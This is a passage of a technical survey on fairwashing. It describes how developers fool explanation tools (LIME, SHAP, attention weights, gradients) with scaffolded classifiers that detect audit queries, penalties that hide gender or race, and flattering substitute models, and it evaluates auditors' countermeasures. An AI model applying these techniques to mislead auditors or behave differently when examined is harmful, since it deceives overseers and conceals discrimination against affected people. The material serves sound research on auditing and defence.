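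If the defendant's decoy is 1, ψ and f give the same output for that person. The decoy accounts for the whole 0.5, and race gets an attribution of exactly 0.

If the decoy is 0, ψ alone would output 0 and give the decoy a contribution of −0.5. But f outputs 1 for the real record, so the output jumps from 0 to 1 when SHAP restores the last missing feature. SHAP averages over all orders, and each feature comes last equally often, so each one gets a tenth of the jump. Race and the eight features that neither classifier uses each get 0.1. The decoy gets −0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4 and still clearly ranks first, because the ranking ignores signs.

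With two decoys and still ten features, each decoy gets half of the −0.5, so its attribution is −0.25 + 0.1 = −0.15, while race still has 0.1. If the detector misclassifies a few perturbed inputs as real records, f classifies those inputs and race's attribution rises slightly. An increase of 0.06 would be enough to rank race first by magnitude. With one decoy, race would need an increase of more than 0.3.

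LIME doesn't have to match f's answer for the real record, and that record has little influence on a line fitted to many copies. The contribution LIME gives to race can therefore drop to zero for everyone. In an example from the 2020 paper, SHAP's contribution for race became much smaller after the manipulation but did not disappear.

### Whether the predictions stayed the same

The method only does what the company wants if e decides real cases in the same way as f. Slack and colleagues measured prediction agreement, the share of real test records on which both give the same answer. Carmichael and Scheirer later reran the experiments:

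| Tool to be misled and study | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, Slack and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LIME, Carmichael and Scheirer | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| SHAP, Slack and colleagues | 91% | 75% | 80% |
| SHAP, Carmichael and Scheirer | 91–93% | 97–99% | 83% |

The claim that predictions stay the same holds for the LIME classifiers but not for the SHAP classifiers. Slack and colleagues describe their SHAP classifiers as "slightly less effective", but on German Credit these classifiers agreed with f 80% of the time, so 20 of 100 applicants got a different decision from the one f would have given them.

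These changes happen when the detector misclassifies a real record as perturbed and passes it to ψ. On COMPAS and Communities and Crime, ψ depends on random numbers, so it should agree with f about half the time. Agreement of 91% on COMPAS therefore suggests that ψ classified about 18% of the real defendants, and agreement of 75% on Communities and Crime suggests that it classified about half of the real communities. A company could hardly deploy such a classifier, although it could reduce the number of changed predictions by choosing a ψ that agrees with f more often.

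The result for Communities and Crime may not be typical, since Carmichael and Scheirer got 97% with one decoy and 99% with two. The gap is far too large to be due to chance with about 200 test records, and neither paper explains it. Carmichael and Scheirer's figures for the other two datasets are close to the originals, so some loss of agreement seems to be normal when the target is SHAP.

The company has to balance hiding the bias against preserving f's decisions on real cases. A detector that labels records as perturbed more readily sends more of the tool's queries to ψ, which hides the bias better, but it also sends more real cases to ψ. With LIME, this trade-off is small because real and perturbed records are so easy to tell apart.

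Even with imperfect agreement, the decisions remain very biased. If the 9% of decisions that changed on COMPAS were spread evenly over both groups, the scaffolded classifier would label 91% of African American defendants and 9% of other defendants high risk. The method does not hide this gap from someone who compares the decisions for the two groups.

### How good the detector has to be

Slack and colleagues also trained detectors with a range of F1 scores on COMPAS and checked how often race still came first. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated this test with the original code and found nearly the same pattern.

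LIME's explanations correctly showed the classifier's use of race until the detector was fairly good, then failed abruptly. Chauhan and colleagues saw the change begin at an F1 of about 0.75, and Slack and colleagues call LIME very vulnerable above 0.8. SHAP's explanations began to worsen at a much lower F1, about 0.45 in the original test and 0.5 in the repetition. But they worsened gradually, and only a very accurate detector could hide race from SHAP completely.

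The abrupt change for LIME probably results from the ranking. If the detector catches 60% of the copies, ψ classifies those and f classifies the rest. For the defendant in the example above, the decoy's coefficient would then be about 0.25 and race's would be about 0.17 in magnitude. Race loses first place once the detector catches more than half of the copies, which should happen at about the same point for most defendants. A detector that caught exactly half and never misclassified a real record would have an F1 of 0.67, not far below the observed turning point. With SHAP, the size of the decoy's contribution varies from person to person, so race loses first place sooner for some people than for others.

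This also makes it generous to count the attack as successful whenever race loses first place, because a regulator who saw race ranked second with a coefficient of 0.17 would still have found the problem.

Good detectors were easy to train for LIME but not for SHAP. Carmichael and Scheirer averaged the share of real records and the share of perturbed inputs that their detectors recognised. This average was 99% on all three datasets for LIME. For SHAP, it was 82% on COMPAS, 85% on Communities and Crime and 71% on German Credit.

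### Attacks built for the wrong tool or settings

The company may not know exactly how the regulator will run the tool. Slack and colleagues varied how quickly LIME reduces a copy's weight with distance from the original record, and how it measures that distance. The manipulation worked equally well each time.

For SHAP, the detector was trained on background values taken from the centres of ten clusters of similar records. The manipulation worked just as well when SHAP used five or fifteen clusters. It worked even better when all background values were zero, perhaps because a record with many zeros is easy to recognise.

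Building a classifier for the wrong tool was a much bigger problem for the company. Classifiers built to mislead LIME failed against SHAP, and those built for SHAP had mixed success against LIME. The paper reports this in one sentence, without figures or an explanation. A likely reason is that a detector trained on LIME's copies learns to detect noisy values. SHAP's copies contain few of these, so the detector classifies them as real records and f answers them. LIME's noise also produces unusual combinations of values, which a detector trained for SHAP may sometimes detect.

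A regulator who uses both tools would therefore have caught the LIME version. This protection probably wouldn't last, because a company that expects both tools could train its detector on both kinds of copies. Slack and colleagues don't report trying this. SHAP's copies would still be harder to recognise than LIME's, so the loss of agreement on real records would probably remain.

Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, are among the researchers who have since misled SHAP by other means.

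### Comparison with manipulated attention

A model with manipulated attention and a scaffolded classifier can both look harmless while relying on gender. Training with a penalty on attention changes the model itself, whereas scaffolding leaves the original classifier f unchanged and adds a detector and a second classifier around it. In their survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) distinguish such purpose-built classifiers from models whose parameters an attacker has adjusted. They also note that most attacks on explanations assume a neural network, while scaffolding works with any classifier.

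An auditor who reads attention weights can already see inside the model, but the manipulation leaves no obvious trace there because the network has the same layers as one trained normally. A scaffolded classifier, by contrast, must keep its code hidden, since anyone who read it would find a detector that chooses between two classifiers. Limiting auditors to queries protects the company's trade secrets, but it also keeps them from finding the scaffold in the code.

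The evidence on whether predictions stay unchanged is also more direct than for the attention penalty. Slack and colleagues compared individual predictions as well as accuracies, and showed that their method preserves predictions when used against LIME but often changes them when used against SHAP.

The explanations also mislead for different reasons. An attention map shows the weights that the model used on the real biography, but the auditor wrongly takes a low weight on "She" as a sign of little influence. The explanation of a scaffolded classifier shows fairly well how the decoy treats made-up records, but the auditor wrongly assumes that the classifier treats real people the same way.

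### Whether LIME and SHAP gave wrong answers

Arguably, the tools worked correctly. The scaffolded classifier ignored race and followed the decoy on the inputs that LIME sent, so 0 is the right coefficient for race. On this view, the fault lies in the choice of queries and in the regulator's conclusion, since LIME's queries did not show how the classifier treats real defendants.

The analysis of SHAP in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) supports much of this conclusion, though the paper doesn't draw it. Taufiq and colleagues show that SHAP values, as usually computed, depend on the model's behaviour outside the range of real data. A developer can therefore change the values drastically without changing the model's output on any real record. Taufiq and colleagues consider that outside behaviour potentially irrelevant in practice and argue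 that an explanation should mainly describe what the model does with realistic data.

The defence works better for LIME than for SHAP, because SHAP is meant to explain the prediction for the real record itself. In the example with ten features, f's decision rested entirely on race, but SHAP gave race the same 0.1 as eight features that had no effect on anything. That value follows correctly from applying the Shapley formula to the scaffolded classifier, but it is plainly wrong as an explanation of why the defendant was labelled high risk.

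SHAP guarantees that a feature gets a contribution of 0 if the model doesn't depend on it at all, but a feature can also get 0 when the model does depend on it. The defendant whose decoy was 1 got a contribution of 0 for race, although race alone decided the case. A regulator who knows about the guarantee could wrongly take that 0 as proof that race played no part.

LIME's defenders face a similar difficulty. A regulator who runs LIME on a defendant's record wants to know how the classifier treats that defendant. A correct description of the classifier's answers on artificial copies of the record helps only if the classifier handles the copies and the real record alike. This is often a reasonable assumption when the developer is honest, but a scaffolded classifier is built to handle them differently.

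## Whether other or improved explanation methods expose the hiding

An auditor who doubts one explanation can run a different method on the same model. This should often expose the hiding in the models described so far, because each developer targeted one kind of explanation. The attention penalty doesn't act on anything that LIME measures, and the classifiers that Slack and colleagues built to mislead LIME failed against SHAP. Agreement between two methods is harder to interpret, since a developer may have designed the model to mislead both.

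### A second method for manipulated attention

Habacker and colleagues repeated the attention experiments with the original code, using five random seeds for each setting, and wrote their own version of BERT as a further check. These are some of their results with the original code and the weaker penalty, λ = 0.1:

| Task and model | Accuracy without impermissible tokens | Base model: accuracy | Base model: attention mass | Manipulated model: accuracy | Manipulated model: attention mass |
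|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon, single-word | 93.4% | 96.5% | 56.4% | 96.3% | 5.7% |
| Surgeon, BiLSTM | 93.6% | 96.7% | 44.1% | 96.6% | 3.7% |
| Surgeon, BERT | 95.8% | 97.1% | 9.1% | 97.3% | 0.007% |
| Gender, BiLSTM | 71.1% | 100% | 95.5% | 100% | 0.07% |
| Reviews, single-word | 49.3% | 68.1% | 49.9% | 69.5% | 16.9% |
| Reviews, BiLSTM | 48.9% | 75.9% | 81.5% | 65.1% | 0.99% |
| Reviews, BERT | 50.2% | 91.8% | 17.4% | 91.5% | 0.04% |

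The main finding held up. In the surgeon task, all three models kept their accuracy while their attention to gender words fell by about 90% or more. The BiLSTM still gave these words 3.7% of its attention, compared with 0.08% in the original experiment, but the stronger penalty reduced this to 0.015%. The manipulation also worked better on the copying task than it had originally. Models trained with the strong penalty copied 99.9% of the tokens correctly and hardly varied between seeds, so a single bad run probably did lower the original average.

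Other results were weaker. In the translation task, λ = 0.1 only reduced the attention mass from 24.5% to 16.8%. On the film reviews, the BiLSTM again lost about ten points of accuracy. The accuracy of Habacker and colleagues' own BERT fell from 91.2% to 85.4% on the reviews with the strong penalty, which they attributed to small differences in the training settings. The evidence that BERT relied on gender words in the surgeon task was also weaker, because the manipulated model was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than a model trained without those words, compared with 2.2 points in the original.

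All of this is still indirect evidence of reliance, because it rests on a difference in accuracy. LIME would provide more direct evidence. The University of Amsterdam group's code includes LIME to determine "if other explanation techniques can be deceived alongside humans", with examples for the single-word model and the BiLSTM. But neither the published article nor the description of the code reports any LIME results.

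LIME would probably reveal the gender words. The penalty changes how much weight a word gets in the attention layer, but LIME deletes the word before the network reads it. In the BiLSTM, deleting "She" also removes the information that the network would have copied to "practices" and "medicine". In the toy single-word model with an attention weight of 0.01 on "She", deleting the word changes the score from −1 to 0, so LIME would measure its full effect.

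The result might be less clear on real biographies. A biography usually contains several gender words, and deleting "she" leaves "her" and "Ms." in place, so LIME may divide the effect among several small coefficients. In the surgeon task, the rest of the text is also often enough to predict the answer. A developer who expected LIME to be used could also add a scaffold to the model. Slack and colleagues tested scaffolds only on tabular data, but a biography with random words missing is probably easy to recognise.

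### Gradients that point to the wrong words

Gradients are another way to check attention. They depend on all of a network's parameters, so they should detect a pronoun with a small attention weight but a large vector.

A developer can manipulate gradients too. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) added a small second network to an ordinary BERT classifier and summed the two outputs. The added network gives nearly the same score to every class, so it has little effect on the decision. But its scores change steeply when the vectors of stop words, such as "the" and "of", change slightly. A function with small values can have a large gradient. For example, 0.01·sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. Because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, the added network can dominate the explanation without affecting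 the answer.

Wang and colleagues tested this on the surgeon task, with the same kind of downsampling as Pruthi and colleagues. They compared three methods. The plain gradient uses the slope at the real input, SmoothGrad averages the slopes over several noisy copies, and Integrated Gradients averages them along a path from a blank input to the real one.

| Method | Stop word ranked first: before | Stop word ranked first: after | Gender pronouns compared with the average token: before | Gender pronouns compared with the average token: after |
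|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.9% | 87.9% | 15% above | 56% below |
| SmoothGrad | 1.9% | 78.9% | 17% above | 51% below |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.9% | 6.7% | 43% above | 54% above |

The plain gradient and SmoothGrad agreed, but both would have misled an auditor. Their agreement is weak evidence because both methods have the same flaw. Integrated Gradients still gave the pronouns more than their share of the attribution.

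The manipulation had little effect on predictions in most tasks. Accuracy in the surgeon task fell from 95.9% to 95.5%, and the manipulated and original models gave the same answer for 99% of film reviews and 98% of the inference examples. The manipulation worked less well on question answering, where the share of exactly correct answers fell from 77.0% to 73.4% and the plain gradient ranked a stop word first in only 41% of cases.

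Integrated Gradients was more robust for a mathematical reason. It gives feature i the contribution

(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × (the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ on the straight line from x̄ to x),

where x is the real input and x̄ is the blank one. These contributions must add up to f(x) − f(x̄). A network with nearly the same output everywhere therefore adds almost nothing to the total, however steep its slopes are at particular points. It can still add a large positive contribution for one word and a large negative one for another, so the protection isn't complete.

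A modified attack partly overcame Integrated Gradients. Wang and colleagues trained the original BERT to have small gradients before adding the second network. On film reviews, Integrated Gradients then ranked a stop word first 46.7% of the time, up from 10.0%, and the model lost no accuracy. On the inference task, the share rose only from 4.0% to 6.2%. They did not report results with this version for the surgeon task. An auditor should therefore not rely on Integrated Gradients to expose hiding by a developer who expects its use.

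Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that are as different as possible. They point out that LIME and SHAP don't use gradients and should be unaffected by this attack. They also say it is unclear whether a single model could mislead every method at once.

### Hiding one feature from six methods

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues came closer to such a model in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*. They took neural networks already trained on tabular data and trained them further with a penalty on the gradient with respect to one protected feature. They then checked six explanation methods, including Integrated Gradients, LIME and a version of SHAP. The datasets were on income, bank marketing, German credit and COMPAS, and the hidden features included gender, race and age.

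The penalty used only the plain gradient, but the effect carried over to the other explanation methods. In the income data, gender's average rank fell by between six and eight places under every method. LIME placed gender among the top five features for about 4,000 training records before the manipulation and for about 29 afterwards. The effect also held for records outside the training set.

The agreement among these six methods is weaker evidence than it sounds because they have a lot in common. Five of them use gradients, including SHAP, which Dimanov and colleagues computed with an approximation called Expected Gradients instead of Kernel SHAP. Only LIME works from outputs alone, but it fits a linear approximation near the record, so it will also give gender a small coefficient if the model's output barely changes with gender throughout that region.

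The developer pays much more for this than Wang and colleagues' figures suggest:

| Dataset | Loss of test accuracy, in percentage points | Test predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 2.7–3.1 | 10–11% |
| Bank marketing | 2.2–2.3 | about 7.5% |
| COMPAS | 2.7–3.2 | 18–19% |
| German credit | 4.2–5.8 | 16–18% |

The ranges cover the different protected features. Dimanov and colleagues describe both the change in accuracy and the number of changed predictions as small, but for COMPAS, nearly one defendant in five got a different prediction. Such a change would be easy to notice in a system already in use. It also makes it unclear whether the further training hid the model's use of the feature or reduced it.

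### Whether the model's reasoning changed as well

If a model stops relying on gender, an explanation that gives gender a low rank is correct. Anyone who claims that a manipulated explanation is false has to show that the model still relies on the feature it ranks low.

Dimanov and colleagues argue that their modified networks still use the protected feature. The networks' accuracy suggests at least some use, since it was higher than that of networks trained with the feature held constant. A model can also have a gradient of zero and still treat men and women differently. Suppose its output is flat around gender = 0 and around gender = 1 but jumps halfway between them. The gradient is then zero for every real person, but changing someone's gender changes the output by the full height of the jump.

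That explains how the plain gradient could miss the reliance, but it fits the LIME results less well. LIME's noise would move many of its copies across the jump, so the linear fit would have a clear slope. The large drop in gender's rank under LIME suggests that the models did lose at least some of their reliance on it. Dimanov and colleagues also plotted the average prediction against the protected feature and found that the relationship could change significantly. So their models seem to combine concealment with real change, and the published figures don't separate the two.

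They also measured unfairness directly, for example by comparing how often the two groups received a favourable prediction. The manipulation made some models more unfair and others less so, with no consistent pattern. This supports their more modest conclusion that a low rank for gender doesn't show that a model is fair. A model that ignores gender can still produce unequal results through other features.

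Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) tested the same objection for image classifiers in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*. They altered an image's pixels in the order of importance given by an explanation and measured how quickly the prediction deteriorated. It should deteriorate quickly if the explanation correctly identifies the pixels that matter.

They ran this test on 10,000 images with an original classifier (74.4% accuracy) and a manipulated version (73.1%), ordering the pixels by each classifier's explanation. With the order from the original explanation, the two classifiers deteriorated almost identically. With the order from the manipulated explanation, both deteriorated more slowly than when the pixels were altered at random. The manipulated classifier therefore still relied on much the same parts of the image as the original, and its new explanation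 highlighted parts that mattered less than randomly chosen ones.

This is much better evidence than unchanged accuracy, though Heo and colleagues show it for only one network and one type of manipulation. An auditor without the original model could still use part of the test, because an explanation is clearly wrong if its top features affect the output less than random features do. But the test relies on altered images, so a classifier that recognises altered inputs could defeat it.

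### Why real data leave explanations open to manipulation

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) explains why gradients can be changed so much without changing predictions. Real inputs occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Training and testing fix a model's outputs on that part, and therefore its slopes along it, but not its slopes in directions that lead away from real data, of which there are usually many.

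One of their examples is a bank that decides on loans by gender and income. Gender is 1 for a man and −1 for a woman, and the score is 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income. The gradient is (0.9, 0.1), which makes the discrimination obvious. The bank now adds a column for taxes, which are always 40% of income. For every real applicant, 0.4 × income − taxes is zero, so the bank can add a thousand times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The new score is

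0.9 × gender + 400.1 × income − 1000 × taxes.

For a woman with an income of 1, gender contributes −0.9, income 400.1 and taxes −400. The sum is −0.8, as before. But an explanation that multiplies each value by its gradient now shows very large contributions from income and taxes and a tiny one from gender.

Anders and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose inputs have D columns, but real inputs vary in only d independent ways. Then for any classifier and any explanation the developer wants to show, another classifier exists that gives the same outputs on all real inputs and has a gradient close to that explanation. With suitable scaling, the mean squared error between the gradient and the desired explanation is at most d/D. With 1,000 columns and 20 independent ways to vary, the bound is 0.02.

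The theorem proves that such a classifier exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. It is also of little use to a developer if d is close to D, as it may be in a small table with few related columns. Anders and colleagues trained image classifiers to give explanations in the shape of the number 42. The explanations closely matched this target on test images, while accuracy changed by about 0.2%. The same manipulated model produced misleading explanations with the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients held up well against Wang and colleagues' basic attack, but it failed here when the training aimed at a chosen explanation. Its contributions must add up to a fixed total, but training can still change how that total is divided among the pixels.

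The scaffolded classifier uses the same freedom, but it changes the outputs on inputs unlike the real data, while gradient attacks need only change the outputs' slopes at the real inputs.

### Keeping only the directions that real data follow

The proposed remedy is to remove the part of the gradient that points away from real data. In the loan example, real applicants never move in the direction (0, 0.4, −1), because that would break the link between income and taxes. Subtracting everything that lies along this direction gives the same result for both classifiers:

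| Gradient | Gender | Income | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Manipulated classifier | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1000 |
| Either classifier after the projection | 0.9 | 0.086 | 0.034 |

The corrected explanation makes the discrimination visible again, but it also attributes some of the prediction to taxes, which the original classifier never used. This is unavoidable because income and taxes always rise and fall together in real records, so the records can't show which one a classifier uses. The same would happen with "Ms." and "she" if they always occurred together.

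With real data, the auditor has to estimate the directions in which inputs can vary. Anders and colleagues did this for simple images of digits and clothes by fitting a flat surface through each image and its nearest neighbours. For more varied colour photographs, they trained a separate network to learn the structure of the data, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They expect the estimation to be difficult and computationally demanding for larger image collections, and they leave text to future work.

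They also tested the defence against an attack designed for it, by training a classifier on the clothing images specifically to manipulate the projected explanations. This was much less successful than the same kind of training against ordinary explanations, which makes the defence more convincing than one tested only on old attacks. But a real attacker might find better ways to exploit errors in the estimated directions. The auditor also needs access to the model's gradients, which a company that allows only queries won't provide.

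### Making LIME's and SHAP's queries more realistic

For an auditor who can only send queries, the closest equivalent is to send inputs that look like real records. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja proposed this against the scaffolded classifier. Their data generators learn how the columns in the training data depend on each other and produce perturbed inputs that follow the same patterns. The two report that this made LIME and SHAP more robust. They also found that IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by sampling, was already the most robust of those they tested.

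Realistic queries make a scaffold less effective because they are harder for its detector to distinguish from real records. If a generator were perfect, its copies would look exactly like real records, so a detector that labelled 60% of the copies as perturbed would also label 60% of real records as perturbed. The harmless classifier would decide those real cases, and the company would lose most of the biased decisions it wanted to keep. Retraining the detector would not help, because the copies would not differ from real records.

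Real generators are not perfect, so a company that knows which one the auditor uses can train its detector on that generator's mistakes. A better generator forces the company to give up more real decisions for the same amount of concealment. The company already faces a similar tradeoff when it attacks ordinary SHAP.

Realistic queries also make the explanation harder to interpret. If a generator has learned that men in the data perform more operations, it will rarely produce a woman with 500 operations. The auditor then sees fewer cases where only gender changes, which are the cases that separate the effect of gender from the effect of the number of operations.

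Carmichael and Scheirer compare the classifier's answer to each of the explanation method's queries with its answers to similar real records. A scaffolded classifier uses a different rule for the queries than for real records, so many of these answers will be inconsistent. The auditor can treat a large number of inconsistent answers as a sign of deception, or compute the explanation without those queries. Carmichael and Scheirer report that this detected the attacks on LIME and SHAP and reduced their effect.

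The advantage over better sampling is that the auditor can learn that something is wrong with the classifier, which a clean explanation would never reveal. However, honest classifiers can also behave strangely on inputs unlike their training data, so an auditor would need to know how often this happens before accusing a company. A company could choose a harmless classifier that agrees more often with the biased one on real records. Its answers to the queries would stand out less, but it would also be a less effective disguise if the agreement came from a feature closely related to race.

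### Combining LIME and SHAP

Chauhan and colleagues tried to get more protection from auditors' existing tools. Their method, SHLIME, multiplies each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. They hoped to combine LIME's resistance to mediocre detectors with SHAP's more gradual decline.

Chauhan and colleagues tested SHLIME on COMPAS with detectors of varying quality. The accuracy of SHLIME's explanations stayed above 0.8 until the detector reached an F1 score of about 0.75, and then declined more slowly than LIME's. The researchers acknowledge that this apparent advantage doesn't come from a fair comparison, because they built the scaffolded classifiers to fool LIME or SHAP and built none to fool SHLIME. They also acknowledge that they haven't checked how well SHLIME explains ordinary models.

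Multiplying the LIME and SHAP values also seems a poor way to find a hidden feature. If the company reduces race's LIME value to 0, the product is 0 whatever its SHAP value. SHLIME would therefore hide race in a classifier built to mislead only LIME, even though SHAP alone would reveal it. An auditor who ran both tools separately and investigated whenever either ranked race highly would catch this case.

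The multiplication also mishandles signs. Chauhan and colleagues justify it partly by saying that SHAP values lie between 0 and 1, but a SHAP value can be negative, such as the decoy's −0.4 in the earlier ten-feature example. Two negative values give a positive product, so SHLIME can show that a feature raised the prediction when both tools show that the feature lowered it.

### Checking explanations against real decisions

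A more thorough way to avoid the scaffold is to use no artificial inputs at all. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, present a method called AXE that scores explanations using only a model's decisions on real records. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions but may do so for different reasons.)

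AXE scores an explanation using only the features that the explanation ranks highest. For each record, it finds the real records that are most similar on those features and uses the model's predictions for them to guess the model's prediction for that record. The score is the share of correct guesses over the whole dataset. By this measure, a good explanation should name features that let someone predict what the model will do.

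In the COMPAS example, a scaffold that misleads LIME hides a rule that uses only race. An explanation that ranks race first would score close to 100%, because defendants of the same race almost always got the same decision. LIME's misleading explanation ranks a column of random numbers first and would score only about 50%. The auditor would know that LIME's explanation was wrong, even though the classifier had answered every LIME query as its developer intended.

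Rawal and colleagues report that AXE detects this kind of fairwashing 100% of the time. The attack they describe misleads explanation tools by changing how a model behaves on inputs unlike real data, and these changes cannot affect AXE. To lower the score of an explanation that includes race, a company would have to change its decisions about real people. This gives AXE a principled advantage over SHLIME, whose success depends on how the company built its detector.

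The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it sounds if the hidden rule uses only race, because no other feature can then predict the decisions as well unless it is closely related to race. A classifier that used race to change one decision in twenty would be much harder to expose, because several legitimate features might predict its decisions better than race does.

AXE also measures whether a feature predicts the model's decisions, not whether the model relies on it. In the loan example, taxes predict the bank's decisions exactly as well as income does, even if the bank never looks at taxes. In the surgeon task, predicting occupation from gender alone is right about 93% of the time, and so is a BiLSTM trained without pronouns and titles, so the two must agree on at least 86% of the biographies. If an auditor put the BiLSTM's predictions in a table with a column for gender, an explanation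 that named gender would get a high score, even though the BiLSTM had never seen the pronouns and titles.

An auditor can therefore use an AXE score to show that a harmless-looking explanation fails to account for a model's decisions, but not to show that the model used gender. To show that the model used gender, the auditor has to change the gender in a record. This again produces an artificial input, which has to be realistic enough that a scaffolded classifier would treat it as a real person.

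## Auditing a provider who may manipulate the model

Not every auditor can change the gender in an input and check whether the output changes. Some see only the explanations that a provider hands over, while others can send queries, run the model themselves or examine the code and data behind it. More access rules out more kinds of manipulation, but no level of access rules out all of them:

| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can find out | What the provider can still do |
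|---|---|---|
| Explanations from the provider | Whether they contradict each other or known decisions | Choose a flattering explanation or invent one |
| Query access | How the answers change when the input changes | Give the auditor different answers from real users, or change the model later |
| The weights | How this model treats any input | Use a different model for real decisions |
| The weights, training code and data | Also how the training shaped the model | Keep quiet about discarded training runs, or use a different model |

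### Explaining an unfair model with a fairer one

A company can mislead people by training a second, simpler model that imitates most of the original's decisions but looks fair, then presenting it as the explanation. This doesn't require altering the original model or fooling any explanation tool. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed how to do this and introduced the term.

Their substitutes were rule lists, which go through a few if-then rules in order and apply the first one that fits. They measured unfairness by the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between the shares of two groups that get the favourable answer. Their program, LaundryML, searches for rule lists that minimize

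(1 − β) · disagreement + β · unfairness + λK,

where disagreement is the share of people for whom the rule list and the original model give different answers, and K is the number of rules. A higher β makes the rule list look fairer, and a higher λ makes it shorter. The program produced 50 rule lists for each setting, so a company could pick the most convenient one.

In the main test, the company had to explain its decisions to a group of people who had complained. The original models were random forests. Aïvodji and colleagues considered only rule lists that were at most half as unfair as the original, and chose the one that agreed with it most often:

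| Dataset and protected attribute | Gap, original model | Gap, substitute | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, gender | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending, race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

They also ran an auditing tool that ranks features by importance. Gender ranked second for the original income model and last for its substitute, and race fell from fifth to thirteenth in the other dataset.

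A substitute can't look fairer than the original without giving some people a different decision. Suppose a bank approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and the substitute approves 55% and 45%. The gap falls from 0.20 to 0.10, and at least 5% of each group must get a different decision. When the groups are equally large, the share of people whose decisions change must be at least half the reduction in the gap. When they aren't, the share can be smaller if only decisions in the smaller group change.

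By this reasoning, the reduction of 0.072 in the income data required different predictions for no more than 3.6% of people, but the substitute's predictions differed from the random forest's for 9.2%. Most of these differences must have had another cause, probably that a short rule list can't reproduce a random forest. Substitutes built honestly have the same problem, so imperfect agreement is poor evidence of fairwashing.

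Answering a single complaint is even easier for the company, because the substitute only has to give the right answer for one person and look fair among similar people. In the income data, with the strongest fairness setting, the program found a substitute with no measured unfairness for each of the 2,634 rejected women in the test.

A follow-up paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), tested whether changes in agreement could reveal the deception, using four datasets and several kinds of model. Logistic regression substitutes that were less than half as unfair as the original agreed with it more than 92% of the time on income, 96% on bank marketing, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on credit default. Substitutes trained without any fairness requirement agreed with the original only slightly more often.

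An auditor cannot count on a substitute tailored to one group of people to fail on another group, or to stop matching after the company updates its model. Agreement was similar for people who had played no part in building the substitute. In one example, a substitute that agreed with a neural network 95% of the time agreed with three other models 93% to 95% of the time.

Aïvodji and colleagues suggest calculating how unfair the fairest and least fair substitutes are at a given level of agreement. A wide range means the company could easily have chosen a flattering substitute, but it doesn't show that the company did so.

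*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi et al., 2022) compared how closely a substitute model agrees with the original model in different groups. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals et al., 2026) summarizes the result: a large difference in agreement between groups can be a sign of fairwashing, but every imperfect substitute will show some difference, and detection methods can't eliminate fairwashing in general.

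The bank example shows one way to pass such a comparison when it measures only how often the models agree. The substitute matches the bank's decisions for 95% of men and 95% of women. An auditor would also have to notice that it wrongly reports rejections for some men and approvals for some women. Anyone who can check this already knows the bank's real decisions and each applicant's gender, and can calculate the gap of 0.20 directly. A fair-looking substitute is therefore mainly a threat when people accept it in place of the real decisions.

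### Choosing among true explanations

A true explanation can also mislead. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the model to reach another decision, and there are usually many to choose from.

In an example from Hinns and colleagues, a lender, Bob, rejects Alice's loan application. He tells her she would have been accepted if she had earned 10,000 euros more and worked two more years. This is correct, but she would also have been accepted if she had been a man. Bob had said he preferred explanations with the fewest changes, so by his own criterion he should have given her the one about gender. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if another available one ranks higher under the provider's real criterion.

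Their experiments show that this is hard to detect even when the provider shares the model, the code and a stated criterion. They generated ten explanations for each person in the income dataset and had a hypothetical provider avoid any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to choose the explanation closest to the person's actual record, an auditor could see that closer ones existed. When he claimed to choose the one with the fewest changes, an auditor could find no evidence of manipulation in the explanations for the first ten people, and only eight explanations that exposed it among the first 100.

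A provider can also look at the candidate explanations first and then announce a criterion that selects the one he prefers. Random variation can help hide this cherry-picking. Explanations that avoid the sensitive features should need more changes, since there are fewer ways to change the decision, but in 25 of 100 comparisons with different random seeds they needed fewer on average than unrestricted explanations. An auditor therefore can't detect cherry-picking from the quality of the explanations alone. Rerunning the provider's code can't rule it out either, because he may have tried other settings and left them out.

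This scenario assumes that Alice, the auditor, can't query the model. With query access, she could submit the same application with only the gender changed and check whether the decision changed, whatever explanation Bob chose to give.

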